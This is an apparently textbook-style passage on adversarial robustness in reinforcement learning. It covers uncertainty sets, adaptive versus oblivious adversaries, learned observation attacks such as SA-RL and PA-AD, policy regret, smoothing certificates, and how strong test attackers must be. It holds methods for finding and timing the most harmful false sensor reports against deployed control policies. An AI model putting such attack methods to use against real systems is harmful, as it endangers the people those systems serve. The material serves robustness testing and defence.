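The developer picks the policy, then an adversary picks the worst transition rule for it. A tester with a finished policy drops the maximum over policies and keeps the minimum over transition rules. Here the adversary chooses the transition rule, whereas in the equation for false reports it chooses the policy's input. Zhang and colleagues consider the robust process better suited to changes in physical quantities such as mass and length.

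The best policy also differs between the two descriptions. Under certain conditions, including the one in the next subsection, a robust process has a policy that is best from every starting state and needs no memory of earlier states. Zhang and colleagues prove that a state-adversarial process may have no such policy. Their example has three states and two actions, with γ = 0.99, and the adversary may report any state as any other. The best ordinary policy has a value of 100 without the adversary and 0 with it, because false reports make it choose the wrong action every time. Choosing at random has a value of 50 in both cases, because it ignores the reported state. Always choosing the first action has a value of 100 from two of the states but 0 from the third. The best policy under attack therefore depends on the starting state.

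### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation gives the true worst case only if the adversary can choose the transitions at each state independently. This condition is rectangularity. In symbols, the set of transition rules is a product of separate sets, one for each state:

$$\mathcal{P}=\mathcal{P}_{s_1}\times\mathcal{P}_{s_2}\times\cdots\times\mathcal{P}_{s_n}$$

The name comes from rectangles, in which any permitted width can go with any permitted height. When the condition holds, the adversary can choose the most harmful transition at one state without affecting its options at others. A program can then compute the worst case for a finished policy state by state, using the same methods as for an ordinary decision process.

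Real uncertainties are often linked across states. Suppose the robot passes the stairs and then a raised door sill. With a heavy load, it has a 10% chance of falling at the stairs and no chance of tipping at the sill. With a light load, it has no chance of falling at the stairs and a 10% chance of tipping at the sill. The load is the same throughout a trip, so the chance of an accident is 10% either way. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose a heavy load at the stairs and a light one at the sill, which raises the chance of an accident to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

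Without rectangularity, the adversary has to weigh harm in one state against harm in another. Grand-Clément shows how hard this can be even when the policy has only one action to choose from. Suppose a robot earns a reward only when it visits the pharmacy. The adversary sets the transition probabilities between rooms, but the probabilities of entering each room must add up to one, as must those of leaving it. This links the adversary's choices across all the rooms. The lowest conceivable return would come from a tour that passes through every room exactly once before returning to the pharmacy. A program that could always find the worst case could therefore also decide whether the corridors allow such a tour. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

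Some linked sets are still easy to handle. If only one quantity is unknown, such as the load, the tester can run the policy at several values and take the lowest return. This becomes difficult when many linked quantities can vary in combination.

### Two routes to the ward

The perturbation model can also change which of two policies has the higher return. Suppose one policy takes the robot to the ward by route A and another by route B. Route A passes the stairs. Its return is 10 on a dry floor but drops by 50 times the probability of slipping. Route B avoids the stairs and returns 8, but this falls to 2 if the robot misreads a sign.

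| Perturbation model | Return of A | Return of B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 10 | 8 | A |
| Slip probability of 0.1 | 5 | 8 | B |
| Misread sign | 10 | 2 | A |
| Slip probability of 0.1 and misread sign | 5 | 2 | A |

Slipping is a disturbed transition, and misreading the sign is a disturbed observation. A tester who examines only one of these disturbances can choose the wrong route for a hospital where the other is more common.

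The verdict also depends on the size of the disturbance. The routes tie at a slip probability of 0.04, so a tester who permits values up to 0.03 prefers A, and one who permits values up to 0.1 prefers B. Treating the misread sign as a matter of chance also changes the answer. If the robot misreads the sign with probability q, route B returns 8 − 6q on average. At a slip probability of 0.1, B is better as long as the robot misreads the sign less than half the time.

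Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal, caused by how the disturbances were chosen. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with an ordinary method and with one that penalises acting differently on similar observations. Without disturbance, the ordinary policy had an average return of 4,620 and the other had 4,487. Random errors in the observations barely affected either, with returns of 4,480 and 4,475. Under the most harmful of five attacks, with errors of the same maximum size, the ordinary policy's return fell to 914 and the other's to 2,076. Because training results vary, they repeated the training at least 15 times, and most policies trained with the penalty did better under attack than the ordinary ones.

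How a disturbance is spread across states can matter too. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewarding a policy for visiting many states helped when obstacles blocked particular regions, while rewarding it for varying its actions was particularly effective against disturbances spread thinly over the whole task. Adding the first reward did not weaken the benefit of the second, so a developer facing both kinds of disturbance can use both.

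### Unchanged actions and preserved return

A policy's score is its return, which depends on both its actions and what they lead to. A tester who adapts the classifier test by checking only whether the actions stay the same under every permitted change therefore leaves out the actions' consequences.

Unchanged actions do guarantee an unchanged return in one case. If a disturbance affects only the observations, and the policy acts the same on every report in B(s) as it does on s, then the world receives the same actions as before. Zhang and colleagues extend this to policies whose actions change a little:

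$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde{V}(s)\big]\le 2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\,r_{\max}\,\max_s\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big)$$

Here r_max is the largest reward in absolute value. D_TV, the total variation distance, ranges from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any group of actions. The bound explains why training for stable actions can help, but it is too loose to certify much. At γ = 0.99 the constant is about 19,800 times r_max, whereas a policy with non-negative rewards can collect at most 100 times r_max. The bound is therefore uninformative once D_TV exceeds about 0.005 in any state.

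If the disturbance affects the transition, a policy can choose the same actions and still get a lower return. A test that counts changed actions would not detect this failure. Suppose a thin film of water near the stairs is invisible to the robot's camera. The robot bears left as it would on a dry floor, then skids and falls.

The return can also stay the same when many actions change. A false report might make the robot pass a pillar on the left instead of the right, which changes a dozen actions, but the robot still reaches the ward in 100 decisions and earns 100 points. But a single changed action near the stairs could make it fall.

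For policies that play Atari games, Zhang and colleagues measured the score under attack and the share of actions they could certify as stable, meaning that no permitted change to the image could alter them. On BankHeist, their most robust policy had a certified share of 98.4%, and its score barely changed under attack, from 1,235 to 1,232. On RoadRunner the certified share was only 47.5%, but the score also barely changed, from 44,638 without an attack to 44,732 with one. A tester who looked only at the certified share would have underestimated the RoadRunner policy's performance under that attack. The result doesn't prove that the attack changed many actions, because the calculation can fail to certify an action that is in fact stable.

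### Whether worst-case sets are too pessimistic

A worst-case test can reject a policy because of a combination of events that would never happen. It can also reward excessive caution. If the slip probability could be anything up to 1, route A's guaranteed return would be 10 − 50 = −40, and the robot would always take route B, even when the floor was dry.

In practice, this caution only sometimes lowers performance when there are no disturbances. On a simulated humanoid, one of Zhang and colleagues' robustly trained policies had an undisturbed return of 6,624, compared with 5,271 for the ordinary policy. Tessler and colleagues also found that training against disturbed actions improved undisturbed performance. But the more robust of the two walkers described above lost about 3% of its undisturbed return.

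A tester can avoid excessive pessimism by basing the size of the set on data. According to Grand-Clément, if the set contains the true transition probabilities with 95% probability, a policy optimised for the set achieves its guaranteed return with at least 95% probability. For route A, 74 passages without a slip would put the slip probability below 0.04 with 95% confidence, since 0.96^74 is about 0.049. The tester could then guarantee a return of at least 8 with the same confidence, assuming that the passages are independent and the floor does not change.

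Another remedy is to link the disturbances, as with the robot's load. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the same unknown probability affects two possible starting states, and the adversary does the most harm when it is high in one and low in the other. If the adversary could set it separately in each state, the best return the developer could guarantee would be 0. Because the adversary must use one value for both, the developer can guarantee 0.25.

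Links over time can matter just as much. Suppose the robot overcorrects, so that at each step it moves sideways by 1.5 times its reported distance from the middle of the corridor. Its position sensor can be wrong by up to 10 cm. If x_t is the true distance from the middle in centimetres and δ_t is the sensor error,

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-1.5\,(x_t+\delta_t)$$

If the robot starts in the middle, a constant error of 10 cm pushes it at most 15 cm off centre, and it settles 10 cm off. If the error switches between +10 and −10 cm at every step, the robot swings 15, 22.5 and then 26.25 cm off centre, approaching 30. With an open stairwell 25 cm from the middle, only the switching error would send the robot into it, although neither error exceeds 10 cm.

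A policy can also learn about a disturbance that stays constant. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, only one of two actions leads to a reward, and the policy isn't told which. At γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory can guarantee a return of about 2.4. A policy that tries one action, observes the result and then keeps to whichever action works can guarantee about 4.3.

Limiting how fast an error may change makes the errors at successive steps depend on each other. For a finished policy, the tester can include the previous error in the state so that the state-by-state calculation works again. Whether the limit is justified depends on the cause of the error. A bent sensor mount produces a nearly constant error, so a test with switching errors would reject the robot because of errors this fault can't produce. An intruder who controls the sensor feed can switch the error at will, so a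 test with only constant errors would miss the fall.

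## Adversaries that react to past actions

The harm an intruder can do with a few false sensor reports depends on what he knows when he sends them. Suppose he can falsify one observation each time the hospital robot makes a trip. A false position report makes the robot fall if it arrives as the robot passes the stairs, and has no effect at any other step. People in the corridor delay the robot unpredictably, so it is equally likely to pass the stairs at any of the trip's 100 steps.

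If the intruder has to choose a step before the trip starts, the robot is at the stairs at that step on 1% of trips, whichever step he picks. If he can watch the robot through a corridor camera, he waits until it reaches the stairs and succeeds every time. A clean trip earns 100 points. Choosing in advance lowers the expected return to 98 at worst, while watching lowers it to −50.5.

An oblivious adversary fixes all its moves before the episode starts, while an adaptive adversary chooses each move after seeing earlier states or actions in the same episode. Both intruders here send one false report of the same size, but the risks they pose differ by a factor of a hundred. A perturbation model that specifies only the size and number of disturbances would not capture that difference.

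Watching helps the intruder because he can falsify only one observation and doesn't know when the robot will pass the stairs. If the robot always passed them at step 60, or if he could falsify all 100 observations, he could do as much harm without watching. Randomly timed disturbances are a poor substitute for an adaptive adversary in a test. A tester who falsifies one randomly chosen observation in each of 100 trips has a 37% chance of seeing no fall.

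### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In research on classifiers, an "adaptive attack" usually means one designed or tuned against the defence being tested. "Defence-aware" is a clearer name, because such an attack need not react to anything during the episode. Suppose the robot ignores any position report that differs from the previous one by more than 20 cm. An intruder who has read the code can prepare a false report that differs by 19 cm and schedule it for step 60, which makes him defence-aware but oblivious. An intruder who watches the robot closely but doesn't know about the filter is adaptive, but he may waste his only false report on a 60 cm jump that the filter rejects.

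*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks that combine both properties. The attacker wants an image classifier to give a chosen wrong label after a small change to the image. He sees only the returned labels, so he submits thousands of altered images and uses each label to choose the next image. The defender compares each new image with earlier suspicious ones and, if it is too similar, returns the second most likely label instead of the most likely one. The label returned for an image therefore depends on the images before it, which makes this a sequential problem even though the classifier never changes.

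Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call an attack "adapted" if someone configured it beforehand to get past a known defence, and "self-adaptive" if it also adjusts to the system's answers. A person first works out what the attack could vary, such as the rotation of the images, to make them look less alike. A reinforcement-learning program then learns how to vary it.

They tested two existing attacks, BAGS and HSJA, on CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 test cases and up to 5,000 queries in each. The table gives the share of cases in which the attack succeeded:

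| Defence | BAGS, default settings | BAGS, learned control | HSJA, default settings | HSJA, learned control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed by hand | 0% | 93% | 7% | 85% |
| Learned, then frozen | 0% | 30% | 0% | 2% |

Learned control raised BAGS's success against the hand-fixed defence from 0% to 93%, but much of this rise may come from better settings in general, because learned control also raised its success from 5% to 100% without a defence. HSJA always succeeded without a defence, so its rise from 7% to 85% against the hand-fixed defence is better evidence that the attack learned to get round it. The learned attacks both trained against the defence beforehand and reacted during the attack, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to this gain.

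With the default settings, the hand-fixed defence would have looked nearly perfect. A defence that stays fixed gives the attacker a stable target to learn from, and Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also let both sides learn at the same time. The BAGS attack then succeeded in 5% of cases and HSJA in 23%, in the outcome most favourable to the attacker.

### What the adversary sees before it moves

Adaptive adversaries differ in how much of the current step they see. Grand-Clément distinguishes three levels of information for an adversary that can change the transition probabilities at every step. At all three, the adversary knows the earlier states and actions.

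Suppose a pillar near the stairs divides the corridor, and the robot can pass it on the left or the right. An intruder with a remote-controlled cleaning machine can wet one side, and the robot slips if it takes that side. He could act at any of these moments:

- **Before seeing the state.** He decides whether to wet the floor before he knows whether the robot has reached the pillar.
- **After seeing the state.** He sees the robot at the pillar and wets one side before it chooses.
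- **After seeing the state and the action.** He sees which way the robot turns and then wets that side.

If the robot always passes on the left, an intruder who knows this needs to see only the state to make it slip every time. If the robot chooses a side by tossing a fair coin, an intruder who must act before the toss succeeds only half the time. An intruder who acts after seeing the robot turn still succeeds every time. Randomising can therefore help when the adversary must act before seeing the system's action and can't predict the random draw.

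The best probabilities need not be equal. Suppose the robot loses 20 points if it slips on the left and 10 if it slips on the right. If it goes left with probability x, it loses 20x on average when the left side is wet and 10(1 − x) when the right side is wet. These are equal at x = 1/3, where the robot loses about 6.7 points on average whichever side the intruder chooses. It could lose 10 points if it always went right, and 10 on average if it tossed a fair coin.

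Randomising also has drawbacks. Without an adversary, the robot would sometimes take the worse side for no benefit. Grand-Clément adds that random choices may be hard to explain in healthcare, where a patient's treatment would depend partly on a random number.

What the adversary sees also affects whether a policy can benefit from memory. In Grand-Clément's example with one rewarded action out of two, memory raised the guaranteed return from about 2.4 to 4.3 because the rewarded action stayed the same. If the adversary can switch it at every visit, before seeing the policy's choice, what the policy learns on one visit doesn't help on the next. The best guaranteed return is then about 2.4 again, which the policy achieves by choosing at random. If the adversary can switch after seeing the choice, the policy can't guarantee any return.

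These levels also help decide when a rectangular uncertainty set is appropriate. With such a set, the robot's chance of an accident came out at 19%. That is too pessimistic if the load stays the same throughout a trip, but correct if an accomplice can swap the load between the stairs and the door sill. Grand-Clément proves that, for a policy without memory, an adversary that acts after seeing the current state can do exactly as much harm as the corresponding rectangular set allows.

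An adversary that acts before seeing the state has to estimate it from the previous state and action, so its task resembles a partially observable decision process. Against such an adversary, a policy may do better by changing its action probabilities over time. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a policy that can do this guarantees a return of 5/16, or about 0.31, while one that must always use the same probabilities in the same state guarantees only 0.30.

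An intruder who falsifies observations usually sees where the robot is and sends a report before the policy draws an action based on that report. The intruder therefore has to choose the report without knowing the action, which is why choosing at random could protect the policy in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example.

### The best attack on a fixed policy

Once the robot's policy is fixed, the intruder faces a decision process of his own. His actions are the reports he can send, and his reward is the robot's loss. If the true state is s and he reports ŝ, the chance that the next state is s′ is

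$$p_{\text{adv}}(s'\mid s,\hat{s})=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat{s})\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

The robot's policy is now part of the intruder's environment, like the slipperiness of the floor. We can therefore search for good attacks using any method that finds good policies for ordinary decision processes.

If the intruder can send only a limited number of false reports, his state must also include the number b that he has left. Let V_b(s) be the lowest expected return that he can force from state s onward. If he sends the report ŝ now and has b false reports left afterwards, the robot's expected return is

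$$Q_b(s,\hat{s})=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat{s})\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s')+V_b(s')\big]$$

At each step, he compares leaving the true report alone with using up one false report:

$$V_b(s)=\min\Big\{Q_b(s,s),\ \min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}Q_{b-1}(s,\hat{s})\Big\}$$

When b = 0, the adversary can only give the true report. A program can start from the end of the episode, where no reward remains, and work backwards to find the best attack for every state.

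Suppose the robot first crosses the door sill, where a false report tips it over with probability 0.3. On half of its trips it later passes the stairs, where a false report always makes it fall, and on the other half it takes the lift. If both accidents are equally bad, an intruder who can send only one false report should wait for the stairs, because waiting gives him a 50% chance of causing an accident and striking at the sill gives him 30%. If the robot passed the stairs on only 20% of trips, he should strike at the sill. A tester whose simulated adversary always strikes at the first opportunity would measure a 30% accident rate in the first case, when the worst case is 50%.

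If a decision process has finitely many states and moves, at least one best attack makes a fixed move in each state. Grand-Clément uses the same argument for disturbed transitions. In that case, the adversary's state is the robot's state together with its chosen action, and the adversary's move is to choose a permitted set of transition probabilities. The intruder could write down the complete attack before the trip, but he would still be adaptive, because he has to watch the robot to know which planned move to make.

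The calculation assumes that the robot's policy does not change. If the robot remembers its last five observations, those observations become part of the intruder's state. If it also learns from each trip, the intruder has to account for how his attacks will change the robot's later behaviour.

### Learned attacks and their timing

Working backwards through every state is practical for a small grid but not for a robot that steers by camera. Testers therefore train an adversary on simulated episodes. The methods SA-RL, PA-AD and Robust SARSA approximate the best false observations differently.

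SA-RL trains the adversary with reinforcement learning. A neural network receives the true observation and outputs a permitted change to it, earning reward whenever the policy under test loses reward. Because the network learns from whole episodes, it can discover early changes that do harm only later. Training is difficult when the network must choose many values, such as the 7,056 needed at every step for a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels.

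PA-AD divides this task between a learned "director" and an "actor". The director decides how the policy's choice of action should change, for example towards bearing left. The actor then computes the permitted change to the image that pushes the policy most strongly in that direction. This means the director only has to learn about the robot's four actions, not thousands of pixels. In PA-AD's standard form, however, the actor needs access to the internals of the policy's network.

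The Robust SARSA attack first estimates the return that follows each action when nobody interferes. At each step, it then looks for a false observation that makes the policy choose an action with a low estimated return. It learns the estimates from sequences of state, action, reward, state, action, which give SARSA its name. "Robust" refers to extra training that keeps the estimates from changing sharply when the action changes slightly.

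This avoids training a separate attacking policy, but the estimates assume that the system will receive true observations from the next step onward. Suppose one false report moves the robot 20 cm towards the stairs, which the robot can easily correct if the next report is true. Robust SARSA will estimate almost no harm from the first report, although three such reports in a row would send the robot down the stairs. SA-RL can learn to send all three.

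As with attacks on classifiers, the return measured under a learned attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return.

An attacker who can disturb only a few steps also has to choose which ones. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) attack game-playing agents with a simple rule. The attacker uses the agent's own network to estimate how much a false observation would reduce the return, and acts only if the reduction exceeds a preset threshold. In Pong, this can concentrate the attack on moments when the ball is close to the paddle. The best threshold would vary during the episode because it depends on the opportunities still to come. In the door-sill example, a low threshold would make the attacker strike too early.

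Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, measure the effect of timing by simulation. They record episodes of a strategy game called CyberStrike, then return to each step and alter one component of the observation. If the policy chooses a sufficiently different action, they play the rest of the episode without further attacks and compare the outcome with the original. They can then rank the steps and the observation components by how much harm an attack on each causes. They require the false observation to be one that could occur in the game, so that it could plausibly come from a faulty sensor.

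The number of possibilities to test grows quickly with the number of attacks per episode. If a robot takes 100 steps per episode and observes ten quantities at each step, a tester who tries one false value for each quantity has 1,000 single attacks to consider, but 495,000 ways to attack two different steps. Bissey and colleagues therefore study one attack at a time and simulate only a sample of those that change the action. Their ranking can identify single attacks that are dangerous, but it can't detect two false reports that are harmless separately and dangerous together. When a person supervises the machine, an attacker may also wait until that person trusts it.

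### Regret when the opponent reacts

Some systems continue to learn during use. Their developers often measure how well they learn by regret, which compares the losses a system suffered with those of a simple alternative. Suppose the robot makes one delivery a day for T days and chooses corridor A or B each time. Let X_t be its choice on day t and f_t its loss, which is 1 if the chosen corridor is blocked and 0 otherwise. If someone reacts to the robot, the loss can depend on all its choices so far. Ordinary regret is

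$$\max_{y}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\Big]$$

The second term is the loss from choosing corridor y on day t after the robot's actual choices on all earlier days. Earlier choices don't affect an oblivious adversary, so the term allows a fair comparison with always using y. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that this is no longer true when the adversary is adaptive. The formula assumes that the adversary still reacts to the robot's actual choices, even though it would have seen different ones if the robot had always used y.

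They propose policy regret, which lets the adversary react to the alternative as well:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big]-\min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

Suppose a porter resents the robot using corridor A. If it takes A on the first day, he blocks both corridors every day from then on. If it takes B, he never blocks either. A robot that chooses its first corridor by tossing a coin will, on average, fail to deliver on 0.5 × 999 = 499.5 of the first 1,000 days. Its ordinary regret is zero, because on each day that A was blocked, B was blocked too. Its policy regret is 499.5, because a robot that always used B would have made every delivery.

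A system can also achieve low ordinary regret by making every alternative look bad. If it finds an action that always provokes the adversary into blocking everything, it can repeat that action and have little regret without learning to choose well.

Arora and colleagues use an adversary like the porter to prove that no learner can keep its policy regret small against every adaptive adversary. Every learner chooses some first action with a positive probability p. An adversary can punish the learner forever for choosing that action, so the learner loses about pT on average over T rounds. The learner gets no warning and cannot undo the mistake later.

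The situation improves if the adversary's memory is limited, so that its response depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. An oblivious adversary has m = 0, and a general adaptive adversary has unlimited memory. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) also uses this scale. An adversary with limited memory eventually forgets each of the learner's mistakes. Arora and colleagues make an existing learning method repeat each action for τ rounds, then give it the average loss over those rounds as a single result. After the first m of these rounds, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the losses in the remaining rounds reflect how it responds when that action is repeated.

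If R(J) is the original method's bound on ordinary regret over J rounds, and τ is greater than m, then the new method's policy regret is at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau$$

Repeating each action for longer reduces the middle term, which counts the rounds when the adversary still remembers an earlier action, but it also gives the method fewer chances to learn. With a fixed number of actions, the repetition length that best balances these effects gives policy regret that grows as T^{2/3}, so the average regret per round tends to zero.

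This can still take a long time. For a robot with two corridors and a porter who remembers one earlier choice, the main term of the bound is about 427 failed deliveries in 1,000, or 43%. Over a million deliveries, it falls to about 4%, and the robot uses the same corridor for about 47 deliveries in a row. These are worst-case figures, and Arora and colleagues left open whether another method could do better.

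A tester can't generally measure policy regret from a record of what happened. The record may show that the porter blocked both corridors on day 500, but not whether the porter would have done so if the robot had always used B. The tester has to run the alternative policy from the first day against an adversary that can react to it.

An agent can also try to predict its adversary. *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments* (Ružejnikov and Guy, 2026) describes an agent that counts the adversary's past actions in each state, uses the counts to estimate the probability of each possible next action, and plans accordingly. The two sides move simultaneously, and the agent sees the adversary's action afterwards. In a simple coin-collecting game, this agent did better than agents that learned without such planning.

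Counting past actions can make the agent slow to adapt when the adversary changes its behaviour. Suppose the agent starts with one imaginary observation each of "left" and "right", then observes the adversary go left 100 times. It now estimates the probability of "left" as 101/102, or about 99%. If the adversary then goes right ten times in a row, the estimate is still 101/112, or about 90%. Ružejnikov and Guy acknowledge that the agent has a limited ability to adapt to sudden changes late in learning. A tester should therefore include an adversary that behaves predictably for a long time and then switches.

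### Certificates against adaptive adversaries

Ruling out a stronger attack takes a mathematical proof. For classifiers, one source of such proofs is randomised smoothing. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times and returns the most frequent label. Suppose that a label appears with probability at least p on the unaltered image. After any change of length at most B, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels, it still appears with probability at least

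$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The proof compares two distributions of noisy images that are identical except that one is centred on the original image and the other on the altered image. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, then identifies the classifier that this shift harms most.

In a sequential task, an adaptive adversary can change the shape of the cloud, which the classifier proof doesn't cover. Suppose the robot adds noise to its position reports, and an intruder can infer from the robot's movement how the noise affected the first step. The intruder falsifies the second report only if the first noise value pushed the robot towards the stairs. If we plot the noise at the first step against the disturbed noise at the second, only half of the cloud moves.

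Kumar and colleagues repair the proof for an adversary whose total disturbance over the episode is limited:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\|\varepsilon_t\|^2}\le B$$

The adversary can divide this total among the steps as it likes and can react to past states, actions and noise. Kumar and colleagues show that randomising doesn't make the adversary stronger, then prove that the worst case over all possible tasks and policies occurs when it puts the whole total into one component of the first observation. This again gives two clouds of the same shape. Roughly speaking, the adversary can change the direction of its disturbance in response to earlier noise, but this doesn't help it in the worst case because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction.

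The resulting guarantee has the same form as the one for classifiers. If the smoothed policy achieves a return of at least R with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any permitted attack

$$P(\text{return}\ge R)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

If the robot completes 99% of its trips when it is not under attack, the guarantee is 91% when B equals σ, 63% when B is 2σ and 25% when B is 3σ. With noise of 10 cm, the guarantee is therefore still useful if a single false report is wrong by 10 cm, but it falls to about 0.4% if the report is wrong by 50 cm.

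Kumar and colleagues certify an expected return by running the smoothed policy many times and estimating how often its return falls below each possible value. They allow for sampling error, apply the guarantee to each of these probabilities and combine the results into a lower bound on the expected return. Unlike a certificate that no action will change, this bound still holds after a harmless change of action, such as a different paddle movement in Pong while the ball is far away.

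Kumar and colleagues tested the method on Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and Mountain Car, using 10,000 episodes for each certified average. In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agents' guaranteed performance under any permitted attack was better than the undefended agents' measured performance under one practical attack. The smoothed agents also did much better under an actual attack than their guaranteed minimum. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the guarantees were too low or the attack was too weak. They prove that the bound is exact for at least one task and policy, but an ordinary game may be far from that worst case.

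Long episodes are a problem for these certificates. The Pong result covers a single point, which typically takes about 100 steps. Kumar and colleagues report that the certificates did not scale to a full game. One difficulty is that errors accumulate when the adversary may add one at every step. If each error can be as large as 0.1σ, their combined size in the formula can reach 0.1σ√H over H steps. For a robot that completes 99% of its trips without an attack, the guaranteed completion rate falls from 91% over 100 steps to 63% over 400 and 25% over 900.

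Increasing the noise makes B/σ smaller, but it also makes the robot's position reports less accurate, which can lower p. The certificate applies only to the policy with noise added, so the robot must keep using that noise in operation. It also covers only false observations. If the floor is wetter than it was during the certification runs, p may no longer be correct, even if nobody attacks.

*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the same kind of noisy policy but uses optimisation to find a lower bound on the average total reward directly, without first bounding the probability of each possible total reward.

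## How strong the test adversary has to be

Certificates cover only some disturbances and work best on short tasks, so most claims that a policy is robust are based on tests in which several attackers tried and failed.

As before, M is the set of permitted disturbances, and the robustness of a policy π is its lowest expected return over M. The tester has tried only some of these disturbances, a subset A. Leaving disturbances out can only raise the minimum:

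$$\min_{m\in A}J(\pi;m)\ \ge\ \min_{m\in M}J(\pi;m)$$

A tester who treats the left side as an estimate of the right side has to assume that the measured returns are accurate and that A contains an attacker nearly as harmful as the worst one in M. The tester can resolve any doubt about the first assumption by running more episodes. The second assumption is the one that fails, and the tester has no similar way to check it, because the worst attacker is what the test was meant to find.

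Suppose 50 attackers falsify the hospital robot's position reports, and the robot's lowest return is 96 out of 100. If all 50 choose their errors at random, or were all trained with settings that kept them from learning anything, the result is little evidence of how the robot would perform against an intruder who steers it towards the stairs.

Testers of classifiers have the same problem, but they can at least run a standard package such as AutoAttack on every model. A learned adversary has to be trained separately against each policy, and that training can go wrong.

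### One policy under different attacks

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained an ordinary policy, with no defence, on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward. They then attacked its observations in six ways, with the same limit on the size of the errors each time:

| Attack | Average return |
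|---|---|
| None | 5,048 |
| Random errors | 4,463 |
| Critic attack, guided by estimates of future return | 3,281 |
| Robust SARSA | 1,049 |
| Largest possible change of action at each step | 918 |
| PA-AD | −69 |
| SA-RL | −213 |

A tester who tried only random errors would report a loss of 12%. SA-RL left the robot with less than nothing.

The most harmful attack differs between tasks. On Hopper, a one-legged jumper, SA-RL cut the ordinary policy's return to 79, while PA-AD cut it only to 823. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, PA-AD cut the return to 336 and SA-RL only to 719. The Critic attack even seemed to help a Hopper policy that Li and colleagues had trained against adversaries, which earned 2,101 undisturbed and 3,156 under attack. A tester therefore can't choose one attack in advance and rely on it for every policy.

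### The attacker's settings

The result can also depend on the settings of a single kind of attack. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, trained policies with six defences and attacked each one with PA-AD in 432 configurations. The configurations combined six values for each of two learning rates with a few values for three other settings. The learning rates control how much the adversary changes after each batch of experience.

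For each defence, they took the 5% of configurations (about 22) that lowered the return most. They compared these lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 22 that share four configurations have a similarity of 4/40 = 0.1. The similarities between defences were low, so the configurations that work best against one defence are a poor guide to those that work best against another.

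A tester who copies the settings from an earlier study may end up with weak attackers. Trying random configurations helps only if the tester tries enough of them. With 30 random configurations, the chance that none is among the strongest 5% is about 0.95^30, or 21%. The chance that none is among the strongest 1% is 74%, and it is still 13% with 200 configurations.

In their main experiment, Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers against each agent, where earlier studies typically used between 30 and about 200. There were 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust SARSA attackers, produced by training each of 776 configurations with three random seeds. Evaluating all six defences took about 8,292 processor-hours per task, or nearly a year on one processor, excluding the search for good training settings for the defences.

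The table shows the lowest return on HalfCheetah under each kind of attack:

| Training method | Undisturbed | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | 401 | −89 | 51 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,940 | 3,797 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,119 | 4,282 | 4,111 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |
| Radial | 4,054 | 4,028 | 4,037 | 4,033 |

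WocaR-RL, which trains an extra network to estimate worst-case returns, had the highest return without an attack and the lowest under attack. Advis, the paper's own method, had the highest worst-case return, at 4,111, down from 4,781 without an attack. It estimates the effect of attacks by reweighting ordinary training episodes. If the policy took an action with probability 0.5 in training but would take it with probability 0.1 under attack, that step multiplies the episode's weight by 0.1/0.5, or one fifth.

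The ranking of the defences is less certain than the finding about attackers. Advis leads Radial by only 83 points, and the standard deviations of both results are several hundred. Radial also lost less than 1% of its undisturbed return, while Advis lost 14%. Andam and colleagues chose which agents to report by testing candidates against the full set of attackers, so new attackers might well lower the returns further. Their main results cover only three simulated tasks.

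WocaR-RL fell to −89 without SA-Reg, Zhang and colleagues' penalty for acting differently on similar observations. The method normally includes SA-Reg, but the experiment left it out to test each method separately. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, added it back and repeated the test. The combined method fell only from 4,786 to 4,397, which is better than Advis. The same paper introduces further methods of its own, which again perform best overall.

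Using many attackers of one kind doesn't make up for leaving out another kind. On Walker2d, the lowest return of a PA-ATLA policy was 4,701 against 600 SA-RL attackers but 1,624 against 432 Robust SARSA attackers, so testing with only the SA-RL attackers would have missed most of the harm.

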